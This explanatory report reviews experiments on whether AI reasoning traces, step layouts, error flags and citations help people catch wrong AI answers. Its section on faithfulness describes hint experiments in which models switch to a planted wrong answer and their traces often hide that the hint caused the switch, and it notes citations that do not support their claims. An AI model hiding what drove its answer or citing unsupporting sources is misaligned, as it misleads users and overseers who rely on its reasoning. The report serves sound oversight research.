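The differences in how often people accepted wrong answers are all well within their margins of error. The 7-point drop with two-sided arguments could easily be chance. An experiment would need about 730 wrong answers per group, or more than 180 people, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true drop of that size. This experiment also does not establish that traces leave over-reliance unchanged, because the true effect could be a rise or a fall of up to 14 points.

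Before seeing each answer, participants also said whether they could solve the problem. On problems they said they could not solve, the trace group did best, with 58.9 percent of judgments correct and the lowest false trust (43.9 percent). The two-sided group got 56.7 percent correct and the answer-only group 46.7 percent. Two-sided arguments did best on problems that people thought they might solve with more time. On problems people said they knew, they did best with no explanation, at 80 percent correct. Splitting the groups this way makes the samples even smaller, but the results give no reason to prefer two-sided arguments for readers least able to check the answer.

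### Judging an answer by how its trace reads

After each judgment, participants said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83 percent of the one-sided arguments, although a different model had written those afterward, and for only 56.5 percent of the traces. The published percentages for the trace group correspond to these counts:

| Did the trace seem helpful? | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
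|---|---|---|
| Yes | 55 of 62 | 43 of 51 |
| No | 20 of 38 | 11 of 49 |

People accepted 87 percent of the answers whose traces they found helpful and 36 percent of the others. But 55 percent of the answers with helpful traces were right, compared with 44 percent of the rest, so finding a trace helpful was a weak sign that the answer was right. People rejected only 8 of the 51 wrong answers whose traces they found helpful. The ratings may exaggerate the connection between finding a trace helpful and accepting the answer, because participants gave them after judging the answer, and someone who had just rejected an answer may have been less inclined to call its trace helpful.

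Weaker AI models show a similar tendency when they judge another model's answers. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B approved 57.8 percent of the answers to a set of factual questions without seeing the reasoning, and even more with it, although only 23.2 percent were right. On simple math problems, some weak judges approved nearly everything after reading the reasoning, which made them look accurate because about 94 percent of those answers were right.

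### Reasoning that competes with what the user knows

A user who cannot judge the AI's reasoning may still know something the AI does not. For example, a manager who has interviewed a job candidate has an impression of the person that is missing from the résumé. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether people still use such knowledge after reading the AI's reasoning.

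Their 752 online participants played hiring managers. Each candidate had scores from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit, and a hidden formula determined how likely the candidate was to be a correct hire:

candidate's total = 1 × education + 1.2 × experience + 1.5 × personality fit

A higher total made "hire" more likely to be the right decision. Participants did not know the weights and had to infer the pattern from ten past decisions. The AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the same ten cases but never saw the fit scores. Participants did not see the scores in the first 20 rounds but did in the next 20, when the researchers told them that the AI still did not. Chen and colleagues set the weights so that the AI would be more accurate than participants without the fit scores but less accurate than participants with them.

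In every round, participants decided on their own, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct final decision. One group saw only a spinning icon and the words "AI is thinking" before the recommendation. Another read a short paragraph of reasoning, and a third read three such paragraphs.

In one example, the candidate scored 1 for education and 3 for experience. The reasoning trace ended in a recommendation not to hire, on the grounds that the company had once rejected someone with the same experience score and a 4 for education. That comparison is reasonable if education and experience are all one knows. But if the new candidate scored 5 for fit and the rejected one scored 1, the formula would favor the new candidate by 12.1 to 9.1.

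| Displayed reasoning | Agreement with AI, no fit scores | Agreement with AI, fit scores shown | Gain in accuracy from fit scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| One paragraph | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Three paragraphs | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

People relied less on the AI once they knew more than it did, whichever version they saw. But those who read reasoning reduced their reliance less, and their accuracy improved less. Three paragraphs of reasoning had about the same effect on agreement as one. These differences are small, but they are estimated much more precisely than those of Palod and colleagues because each group made about 5,000 final decisions in each half of the experiment.

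The last column compares improvements, not final scores. Chen and colleagues note that reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first half, when following the AI was a good idea. Some of the smaller gain therefore reflects a higher starting point, and people who read three paragraphs did not necessarily end up 3.2 points less accurate than those who read none. The experiment does show that the reasoning made people agree with the AI more, both when that was desirable and when it was not.

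Gemini's raw reasoning was too long to read in the time available, so Chen and colleagues showed people a version that a model had rewritten as three reasons supporting the decision, in the voice of somebody thinking aloud. The rewrite had to reach a clear decision and could not call the case difficult. Raw traces often contain hesitation and self-correction, which might have reminded people that the AI could be wrong. The rewrite was closer to a one-sided argument, so the findings apply more to polished summaries than to raw traces.

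### Flawed steps and confident wording

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, asked people directly whether a piece of reasoning contained a factual or logical error. Each of 800 participants saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, an AI model's step-by-step reasoning about it and the model's verdict on whether the behavior was morally acceptable. Two people had checked the original reasoning. The researchers left some of it intact and altered the rest by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or inserting a detail that was not in the picture or description.

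Park and colleagues used a collection of labeled moral scenarios. Half the verdicts matched the label and half did not. The labels record annotators' opinions, so a "wrong" verdict is only one that differs from the annotators' view. The table shows how often participants reported an error in the reasoning.

| Reasoning | All verdicts | Verdict matched the label | Verdict did not match |
|---|---|---|---|
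| Sound | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |

Missing steps were by far the hardest to notice. A contradiction or an invented detail appears on the screen, and participants could compare the detail with the picture, but nothing marks where a step is missing. Missing steps also seem to be the most common flaw in practice. Park and colleagues used a model to examine reasoning from six AI systems, and it found missing steps in roughly 56 to 68 percent of cases. Some of these omissions may be harmless, because a step can be too obvious to state.

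Park and colleagues found that people who agreed with a verdict reported fewer errors, and they interpret this as a lack of scrutiny. The results split by verdict suggest another explanation, that disliking the conclusion made people more ready to criticize the reasoning but hardly better at telling sound reasoning from flawed. People reported more errors when the verdict was wrong, even if the reasoning was sound. Subtracting these false alarms from the error reports for flawed reasoning leaves 27 points for missing steps when the verdict was right and 21 when it was wrong. The corresponding figures are 51 and 55 points for contradictions, and 47 and 51 for invented details.

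The researchers also varied the wording of the reasoning, using words such as "might" and "perhaps" in a hedged version and "definitely" and "without doubt" in a confident one. Participants reported errors 50.4 percent of the time with hedged wording, 47.0 percent with neutral wording and 40.5 percent with confident wording. Their trust in the system was about the same across the three, so asking users how much they trust it would not have revealed the difference. The three rates average 46 percent, but people flagged about 58 percent of the flawed reasoning, so the rates appear to include reports about sound reasoning. Some of the drop may therefore be a reduction in false alarms. However, the drop was largest for missing steps, where people had the least evidence to judge by.

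People who missed a flaw gave the system an average trust rating of 3.12 out of 7, about the same as people who read sound reasoning (3.23). Those who reported the flaw gave it 1.99. Average trust was below the middle of the scale even among people who read sound reasoning, although Park and colleagues warn of blind trust. Everyone in the study read some reasoning, so we can't tell whether people would have judged the verdicts better without any. Participants also knew what to look for because they were asked about errors, and users without such a prompt would probably notice less.

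### Readers who can check

Explanations help more when readers can check them. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 people logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI's suggested answers were right 60 percent of the time. People who saw only the suggestion answered 48.5 percent of the questions correctly, while those who also saw the AI's explanation got 72.5 percent right.

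The explanation helped whether the suggestion was right or wrong. People followed 89.2 percent of the right suggestions with it and 62.5 percent without it. When the suggestion was wrong, they found the correct answer themselves 47.5 percent of the time with the explanation and 27.5 percent without it. Each group faced only 80 wrong suggestions, but the 20-point difference is larger than the sampling margin of about 15. Explanations by human experts helped less: people who saw them answered 55.5 percent of the questions correctly.

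An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each sentence of the explanation with the passage and see where the explanation goes wrong, even if finding the answer unaided would have been difficult. LSAT questions therefore satisfy Fok and Weld's verification condition. The exam problems in Palod and colleagues' experiment usually did not, because checking a step required physics or calculus that the participants lacked.

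The same research team got a different result with visual puzzles, in which people choose the missing panel in a grid of shapes. In one experiment, 27 people answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation in words or as a heat map. Their accuracy was 37.0 percent alone, 49.8 percent with the AI's answer and 48.8 percent with the explanation. Their average confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation, although their accuracy did not improve.

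Specialists can check far more than laypeople, but seeing reasoning does not always help them catch more errors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the diagnosis with little or no explanation.

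Part of this gain came from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its own accuracy from 75 to 80 percent, so the radiologists in that group had more correct diagnoses to follow. When GPT-4 was wrong, they adopted its diagnosis 30.4 percent of the time with the reasoning, and 25.0 or 30.6 percent of the time without it, depending on whether the brief accompanying comments were accurate. These figures do not support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct errors. In the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or equally wrong for every group, the reasoning made no significant difference. Radiologists did follow wrong advice less often with the reasoning than with a list of five possible diagnoses, which led them to adopt GPT-4's first choice in 63 to 80 percent of the cases where it was wrong.

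### Traces that leave out what changed the answer

Readers who can follow a trace may still be misled if its faithfulness is low. Researchers test faithfulness by planting a hint in a question and checking whether the model admits using it. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did so in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), and Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights anyone can download. It works as follows:

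1. The model answers a multiple-choice question, and the researcher records its answer and trace.
2. The model answers the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option. One hint says that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. Others claim that the model itself chose C in an earlier conversation, or that C comes from a stolen answer key.
3. If the model switches to C, the researcher counts the hint as having influenced it.
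4. A second model reads the new trace and decides whether it acknowledges relying on the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers whose traces acknowledge the hint:

faithfulness rate = influenced answers with the hint acknowledged ÷ all influenced answers

Suppose a model answers B to a biology question, switches to C after reading about the professor, and then argues for C entirely from biology. The argument may be fluent and convince a layperson, but it hides that the model would have argued for B if it hadn't read about the professor.

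The Anthropic team found faithfulness rates of 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek R1. The 12 models Young tested averaged 69.7 percent, ranging from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for a later DeepSeek model. Model size did not predict the rate. Models acknowledged the stolen answer key in 79.4 percent of cases, the professor in 53.9 percent and their own supposed earlier answer in 35.5 percent.

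The higher rates do not necessarily mean that newer models are more honest. Young measured 74.8 percent for DeepSeek R1, almost twice the Anthropic team's figure, and suggests that more explicit hints, updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment may explain the gap. The definition greatly affects the measured rate. An alternative method, which searched traces for telltale phrases and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of models, put the overall rate at 82.6 percent. For the professor hint, it gave 97.3 percent instead of 53.9, because a trace can contain a mention of the professor but no statement that the professor's opinion determined the answer.

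Traces were still much more revealing than answers. A rough keyword count found words related to the hint in about 87.5 percent of the traces and 28.6 percent of the final answers. For one OpenAI model, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Even a user who knows no biology learns something useful from reading that the model deferred to a professor's supposed opinion, and the answer alone would usually not reveal this. If a company replaces the trace with a summary, the user sees that warning only if the summarizing model keeps it.

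### Why a faithful trace can still fail a reader

Even if a trace leaves nothing out, readers may misunderstand how one part of it led to another. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested this with traces from DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 on grade-school math problems. They deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write the next sentence again. If the meaning changed, the original sentence had depended on the deleted one.

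Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions. For each question, they saw a highlighted sentence in a reasoning trace and chose which of four earlier sentences it depended on. Participants were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing, and nobody scored above 48 percent. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants chose the same sentence, that choice was right 40 percent of the time. Experience with AI made no difference.

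One trace concerned a man who runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week, and the highlighted sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." Deleting an earlier sentence, "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," made the model go on to something else instead. The earlier sentence that restates the length of a sprint is an obvious choice for what led to the highlighted one, but deleting it changed nothing, probably because the length was still in the original question.

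Knowing which sentence prompted which matters less to a user who only wants to know whether one answer is right, as Fok and Weld argue about faithfulness. Anyone can confirm that 3 × 3 × 60 is 540 without knowing this. All the answers in the experiment were correct, and nobody had to look for an error. Levy and colleagues also removed only one sentence at a time, so a fact that appeared twice could look unimportant even if the model's output depended on it.

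A bad step can also lead users to reject a correct answer. On the hardest grade-school problems in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), 31.6 percent of the correct answers came with invalid traces. More than half of the invalid traces passed every check of their form and arithmetic, and failed only because a step did not fit the relationships in the problem. The researchers also tested how much the content of a trace matters by training models on traces swapped between unrelated problems. These models never produced a valid trace, yet they answered 82 percent of familiar kinds of problems correctly. They may have done useful computation that the text did not show.

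In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people who looked for errors in reasoning traces reported that long traces overloaded them, and that self-corrections and abrupt jumps made it hard to connect a premise to its conclusion. Some concentrated on the initial plan, others on key assumptions or on passages where the model repeated itself. Several stopped relying on the trace and checked steps through a web search or against what they already knew.

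## Does a clearer layout of the reasoning help?

People who get lost in a long trace may be struggling more with its presentation than with the reasoning itself. If so, dividing the steps up, labeling them and showing which depend on which could make the trace useful for checking. Several research teams have built displays that do this since 2025, and some have counted how many errors people find with them.

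### Text written for the model

Raw traces are hard to read. In *RETRACE*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) cite a small reasoning model that averages more than 15,000 tokens per math question, which would take a person about 45 minutes to read. They also asked DeepSeek R1 how many years passed between the end of a truce in 1410 and a peace treaty in 1422, and 88 percent of the steps in its trace were checking and revising.

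Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, tested whether the traces that people find readable are also the ones that improve models. They trained separate versions of four small models to answer questions, each version on one kind of reasoning text: R1's traces, summaries of those traces, after-the-fact explanations, or short derivations that a program assembled from the relevant facts. Three of the four models were most accurate after training on R1's traces.

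The 25 people who rated each kind of text liked those traces least. They rated how easily they could follow the steps at 3.46 out of 5 for R1's traces and 4.84 for the program's derivations. They also found R1's traces about twice as mentally demanding. Nobody had to find an error, so the ratings don't show how well people can check either kind of text. They do suggest that training for accuracy won't also make traces readable, and that users need a separate version, even though rewriting may make it less faithful.

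### Ways to arrange the steps

In one problem from the experiments below, a bathroom floor is 10 tiles wide and 20 tiles long, each tile measures 6 inches, and the question is the area in square feet. A plain trace converts 60 inches to 5 feet and 120 inches to 10 feet, then multiplies them to get 50. Designers have several ways to arrange this:

- A plan comes first (find the width, find the length, multiply), and the calculation follows.
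- The model splits the question into subproblems, such as how wide the floor is in feet, and answers them in turn.
- Each step names the earlier steps it relies on. The multiplication would point back to both conversions, perhaps with lines in a diagram.
- A timeline or a set of nested blocks groups the steps into phases, with a short summary of each. Clicking on a phase opens the original text.
- A program checks the steps and flags the ones that look wrong.

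Some designs also let users intervene. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) displays the trace as a hierarchy of topics that users can edit, and *Vis-CoT* (2025) describes a diagram in which users can delete faulty steps and add their own premises. *Criticality* (Chang, Srinivasan and Palani, 2026) attaches supporting and contradicting evidence to each claim. Its 13 participants gave better reasons for their decisions than they did with ChatGPT, but giving reasons is a different skill from catching errors.

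### Planted errors in six formats

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested six formats on 50 people from university classes. GPT-5 answered grade-school math problems, logic puzzles and factual questions in every format. The formats were a direct answer, plain steps, plans, subproblems, the majority result of five samples (self-consistency), and a general template for the type of problem with the details filled in.

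Of 140 problems, the researchers kept only the 27 that GPT-5 answered correctly in all six formats. Otherwise a format could have looked good just because it made GPT-5 more accurate. They then planted a single error, either a miscalculation or a false premise, in some of the traces. Participants picked the step they thought was wrong, or answered that there was no error or that they could not tell.

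The table gives the raw counts. An answer of "cannot tell" counts as noticing an error if there was one and as a false alarm if there wasn't, so the third column covers only people who named a step. Discrimination here means telling sound traces from flawed ones, rather than right answers from wrong ones.

| Format | Planted errors noticed | Right step named | False alarms | Discrimination | Votes for most helpful |
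|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 | 3 of 24 | 84 points | 3 |
| Plain step-by-step text | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 | 2 of 26 | 84 points | 11 |
| Majority of five samples | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 | 13 of 104 | 81 points | 0 |
| Plan, then solution | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 | 5 of 26 | 77 points | 13 |
| Subproblems | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 | 5 of 24 | 71 points | 11 |
| Template | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 | 4 of 23 | 79 points | 7 |

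People located the error 95.5 percent of the time with plain text and raised false alarms on 7.7 percent of the error-free traces. They located it 57.1 percent of the time with a plan followed by its solution, the format that got the most votes, and raised false alarms on 19.2 percent. Lim and colleagues conclude that the formats people prefer are not the ones that help them most.

The counts support part of this. The difference in locating errors is 38 points, with a margin of error of about 23 points, so it is probably real. The difference in false alarms amounts to only three judgments, and both it and the 7-point difference in discrimination could easily be due to chance. People noticed nearly all the planted errors in every format, including the direct answer.

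The preference for plans is also weak, at 13 votes to 11. When Lim and colleagues asked which format made wrong steps easiest to detect, plain text got the most votes (16, against 6 for the plan), so participants had a fair idea of what had helped them. The mismatch with what helped is clearer for confidence, where 16 people chose the plan as the format that made them most confident about whether to trust the reasoning and only 4 chose plain text.

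People located errors almost as well when the reasoning was divided into subproblems as when it was plain text, so dividing it up did not always make errors harder to find. A plan may make them harder to find because it lists each operation before the calculation carries it out, so a mistake can seem to belong in two places. All 12 people who found the right step in the plan format misjudged the type of error, whereas 10 of the 21 who found it in plain text identified the type correctly.

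The experiment made errors unusually easy to notice. Each participant judged the same problem in all six formats, in random order. After one or two formats, they knew how the solution went and could spot an error when a number changed from one format to the next. Someone who sees only one answer can't make that comparison. The experiment also used only problems that GPT-5 could solve in any format, so the results don't show how people cope with the mistakes it makes on its own.

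### Steps that stand on their own

Users who want to fix an answer need to know where the error is, though they may not if they only want to accept or reject it. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested an interface for both judging and fixing answers. The design draws on cognitive load theory, which separates the difficulty of a task from the extra effort that poor presentation causes. Each reasoning step contains its goal, premises and result, so a reader can check it without remembering the other steps. Clicking on a premise highlights the steps it came from. A user who finds a mistake comments on that step, and the model keeps the earlier steps and redoes the rest.

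Eighty people each checked four of Llama 3.3's solutions to math problems, two right and two wrong. Thirty-seven saw the linked steps and 43 saw ordinary step-by-step text.

| Measure | Linked steps | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (out of 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (out of 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Trust (out of 7) | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| Wrong solutions successfully corrected | 36% | 60% |
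| Average length in tokens | 1,088 | 345 |

Only the differences in ease of use and usefulness were statistically significant. The margins of error were about 11 points for judging solutions and 30 for correcting them, so the new layout could have made users better or worse at either task.

The correction rates include only people who recognized at least one of the two wrong solutions. That was 13 of the 37 people with linked steps, the layout users rated more useful, and 24 of the 43 with ordinary text, or 35 and 56 percent. This 21-point difference also favors ordinary text, but its statistical significance is borderline. Llama also wrote a separate solution for each format, so its mistakes may have been harder to spot in one than in the other.

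Schröppel suggests that the extra length may have canceled out the benefit of the structure. The token counts include tags that users don't see, but the visible text is also longer, because a self-contained step has to repeat what ordinary text leaves implicit. At a normal reading speed, a grade-school problem could take up to three minutes to read instead of one. Users spend that extra time on every answer, including the correct ones.

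A correction could also fail if the user picks the wrong step. If the mistake is in the second step and the user comments on the fourth, the model keeps the mistake and builds on it again. Schröppel does not report how often this happened, but in Lim and colleagues' experiment, nine of the 21 people who named a step in the plan format chose the wrong one.

### Showing the same steps differently

The best evidence for a clearer layout comes from an experiment that presented the same reasoning in different formats. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 students solutions to grade-school math problems in one of four formats: plain text, interactive text, lines resembling computer code, or a graph linking the quantities. The last three were interactive, placed the problem and a short summary of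 its numbers beside the reasoning, and gave each quantity its own color throughout.

| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Wrong step located | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code-like steps | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

The first column of results is weaker evidence than it looks, because nine of every ten solutions were wrong. A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90 percent, more than any group did. Each student saw only one correct solution, which is too few to tell whether the interactive formats led students to call more correct solutions wrong. The gain in locating errors is better evidence, because students can't identify the wrong step just by suspecting that a solution is wrong.

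Zhou and colleagues also report the same test result, to two decimal places, for judging solutions, locating errors and time. Three different measures would almost never produce identical results, so some of the figures are probably misprints. Their separate comparisons of each interactive format with plain text favor the interactive formats on both measures of accuracy. None of the differences in time were significant.

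How well students judged the solutions did not differ significantly among the three interactive formats, so the graph itself may matter less than the aids all three shared. If a solution to the floor problem uses 8-inch tiles by mistake, a reader who sees the original number beside the reasoning, in the same color, can spot the mismatch without searching. This makes the step easier to verify, as Fok and Weld's condition requires. A plan or a restated premise gives the reader more sentences to check and may not put the original number closer to the reasoning.

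### Understanding the trace without judging better

Felder and colleagues also kept the original text but hid most of it at first. Their system, ReTrace, uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort an R1 trace into four phases: defining the problem, finding a first solution, checking and revising, and settling on an answer. Users see a summary of each phase, either along a timeline or in nested blocks, and can open it to read the original text.

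Eighteen people used the timeline, the blocks and the raw text, with a different problem for each format. Their summaries of R1's strategy scored a median of 1.5 out of 2 with either the timeline or the blocks, and 1 with the raw text. They found the blocks significantly less work than the raw text, and 17 of the 18 preferred either the timeline or the blocks.

People also estimated what share of R1's trace was checking. Their median error was 14.6 percentage points with the raw text and 0.3 with either display, but both displays showed the share, so this mostly tests whether people could read the number. With the timeline, 8 of 18 people correctly identified the step at which R1 became confident in its answer, compared with 11 with the raw text and 13 with the blocks.

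None of this helped people judge the answers better. Seventeen people judged the answer correctly with the raw text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. There was almost no room for improvement, because the questions were very easy. In one, a woman sells 48 hair clips in April and half as many in May, and a reader can add up the total faster than they can read an explanation of it. The new displays did not save a significant amount of time either.

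### Automatic error flags

A summary makes a trace shorter but doesn't tell the reader which part to doubt. The system in *When the Chain Breaks*, called ReasonDiag, tries to do that:

1. A language model picks out the sentences that make a checkable claim and identifies the earlier sentences that each one relies on.
2. For factual claims, the software searches the web for evidence.
3. For inferences, a model translates the sentences into formulas, and a logic program tests whether the conclusion follows.
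4. The display marks suspect steps in red and draws lines to the later steps that depend on them. Clicking on a step shows the reason for the flag.

The designers set it to flag too much rather than too little. It counts missing or conflicting sources and any unstated assumption as errors. On 13 traces with 1,171 checkable sentences, it caught 80 percent of the errors that human annotators had found, but only 31 percent of its flags were right. A simpler method, asking GPT-5 whether each sentence was wrong, caught 66 percent of the errors, and 43 percent of its flags were right.

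At ReasonDiag's average rates, a trace with ten errors would get about 26 flags, 18 of them false. On the worst trace, only 5 percent of the flags were correct. Many false flags came from a single early misjudgment that spread to every step relying on it. The designers argue that false flags matter less than missed errors, because checking a short list of flagged steps is quicker than searching the whole trace. That is true for readers who can check a flagged step, but other readers can't tell the eight correct flags from the 18 false ones.

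Sixteen people tried the system on two reasoning traces that contained errors and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. A mathematics student traced one wrong answer to a subtraction where the model wrote that it would borrow from the thousands digit but never reduced it. A machine learning student traced a baseball statistic back to a sentence where the model described it as uncertain, before using it as fact in later steps. Neither problem would have been visible in the final answer alone. But no one looked for the errors in the plain text for comparison, and the study does not report how many participants judged the answers correctly.

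### Length, attention or easy problems

Length could plausibly explain Schröppel's result, but no one has tested this by changing the length while keeping the layout the same. It explains the trouble with plans less well, because almost everyone who read a flawed plan and solution noticed that something was wrong, and many then looked in the wrong place. This suggests that their attention was misdirected. However, Lim and colleagues caution that their formats also differed in length, wording and detail.

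The samples are too small to rule out any of these explanations. An experiment like Schröppel's would need about 270 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of six percentage points in the share of correct judgments, whether linked steps lowered or raised it.

The choice of problems is another weakness, and adding participants would not easily fix it. All four experiments that compared layouts relied partly or entirely on grade-school math, which most adults can do without help. Even Llama 3.3, now an old model, gets about 96 percent of such problems right. At the other extreme, the readers in Palod and colleagues' experiment lacked the necessary physics and calculus, which a clearer layout would not have supplied. A clear layout should help most between these extremes, when a reader can check each step but can't keep dozens of them in mind. The traces that people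 examined with ReasonDiag, one of which had 97 steps, come closest to this case.

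## Sources and confidence marks in factual answers

To check a factual claim, people need evidence from outside the answer, or at least a sign of which statements to look up. They can check a floor area by redoing the arithmetic on the page, but they can't find out whether Neptune has more than 13 moons by rereading the answer. Chatbots and AI search tools provide outside evidence as citations. Designers have also tried coloring or labeling the parts of an answer that are likely to be wrong.

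### How an answer gets its citations

Most systems that cite sources use retrieval-augmented generation, which works roughly like this:

1. Software splits web pages or documents into passages.
2. A program called a retriever scores each passage against the user's question and keeps the best few.
3. The software adds these passages to the prompt, along with the question and an instruction to answer from them.
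4. The model writes the answer and, if the prompt asks for it, puts a passage number after each statement.
5. The interface turns the numbers into links.

Some retrievers count the words that a passage shares with the question and give rare words more weight. A common method of this kind is called BM25. Others convert both texts into lists of numbers, q and p, and measure how closely the lists point in the same direction:

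cosine similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

With two numbers per list, q = (3, 4) and p = (4, 3) give (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while changing p to (4, −3) gives 0. A high score means the texts are about similar things, but one may not support the other. For example, "Neptune has 14 moons" and "Neptune has 12 moons" would probably score close to 1.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, built a system like this to check claims against Wikipedia. For each of 200 claims, it retrieved ten paragraphs and asked ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, whether the claim was true. ChatGPT was right 59.5 percent of the time without the paragraphs and 78 percent with them. The ten paragraphs contained all the necessary evidence for 81.5 percent of the claims, but even for those, ChatGPT was wrong about one time in five.

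A citation can also fail to support its claim. The model usually generates the passage number like any other token, without checking that the passage backs the statement. Invented links are now fairly rare. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) puts them at 1 to 2 percent of citations, in answers that averaged between one and eight citations each. Real pages that don't back the claim have been a bigger problem. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) cites an earlier audit of AI search engines in which sources fully supported only 51.5 percent of the cited statements.

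A model can write a fact it learned in training and then cite a retrieved passage that happens to agree, so even a citation that supports a claim may have played no part in producing it. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) reports that Wallat and colleagues found this in up to 57 percent of cases, though they tested only one model and used documents they had altered to provoke this behavior. For a reader checking one answer, this matters less than whether the cited page supports the claim, for the reasons Fok and Weld give about faithfulness. It matters more when the facts have changed since the model's training, because an answer from memory may be out of date.

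Readers who don't open the links can't notice these faults, and the links may still reassure them. According to *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), Li and Aral found that links and citations, even wrong or invented ones, raised Americans' trust in AI search. The students in Ouyang and Narechania's study rarely opened references but gave high satisfaction ratings, including to a chatbot whose references were less accurate.

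### Reading the passages or reading an explanation

Si and colleagues tested whether people judge claims better with retrieved passages or with a model's explanations. Eighty online workers, 16 in each of five groups, judged 20 claims each. Half the claims were false, and their writers had designed them to fool people. One group saw only the claims. The other four groups also saw either the ten retrieved passages, ChatGPT's verdict with a short explanation, ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim, or the passages together with the verdict and explanation.

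The table shows how often people judged claims correctly when ChatGPT's verdict was right and when it was wrong. When the verdict was wrong, every incorrect judgment agreed with it, so discrimination is the sum of the two columns minus 100. For the three groups that never saw the verdict, discrimination is based on how often their judgments happened to match it.

| What people saw | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong | Discrimination |
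|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 10 points |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% | 33 points |
| Verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% | 22 points |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% | 29 points |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% | 30 points |

Overall, people were right 73 percent of the time with the passages and 74 percent with ChatGPT's explanation. Those who read the explanation took 1.0 minutes per claim instead of 2.5, but they accepted ChatGPT's verdict in 65 percent of the cases where it was wrong. They did well overall because ChatGPT was usually right, and they would have scored 78 percent by copying every verdict.

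If people kept behaving as they did here, the better display would depend on the model's accuracy, p. The two displays lead to equally many correct judgments when

0.87p + 0.35(1 − p) = 0.79p + 0.54(1 − p),

which gives a p of about 0.70. With a model that was right 95 percent of the time, people would judge about 84 percent of claims correctly with the explanation and 78 percent with the passages. They would still catch more of the model's errors with the passages, 54 percent instead of 35.

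The arguments for and against made people more skeptical in general. They agreed with ChatGPT's wrong verdicts 44 percent of the time instead of 65, but with its right verdicts only 73 percent of the time instead of 87. Both changes were statistically significant, unlike the drop in accepted errors with two-sided arguments on science problems. Some of the arguments were obviously wrong, such as the argument against the Neptune claim that 14 moons contradicts "more than 13". Other errors were harder to spot. ChatGPT supported a false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins by stating that Wikipedia ranked him third, when it ranked him fifth. Forty-two percent of people's written reasons were based on which side sounded more convincing.

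With both the passages and the explanation, people took 2.7 minutes per claim and had no significant advantage over seeing the passages alone. When ChatGPT was wrong, they were correct 43 percent of the time with both and 54 percent with just the passages, although with so few people the difference could be due to chance.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a newer model. Participants checked details that an AI system had extracted from science news articles, such as where a study took place and what it found. On average, 30 percent of the details were wrong. People who saw three passages chosen by BM25 judged the details faster than people who had the full article, and about as accurately. People who saw a model's explanation were also fast but missed more errors. The explanations were mostly one-sided because the prompt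 had told the model to justify the extracted detail. Irons and colleagues suggest sending people to the full article for complicated details, such as the main finding.

### Links beside a chatbot's answer

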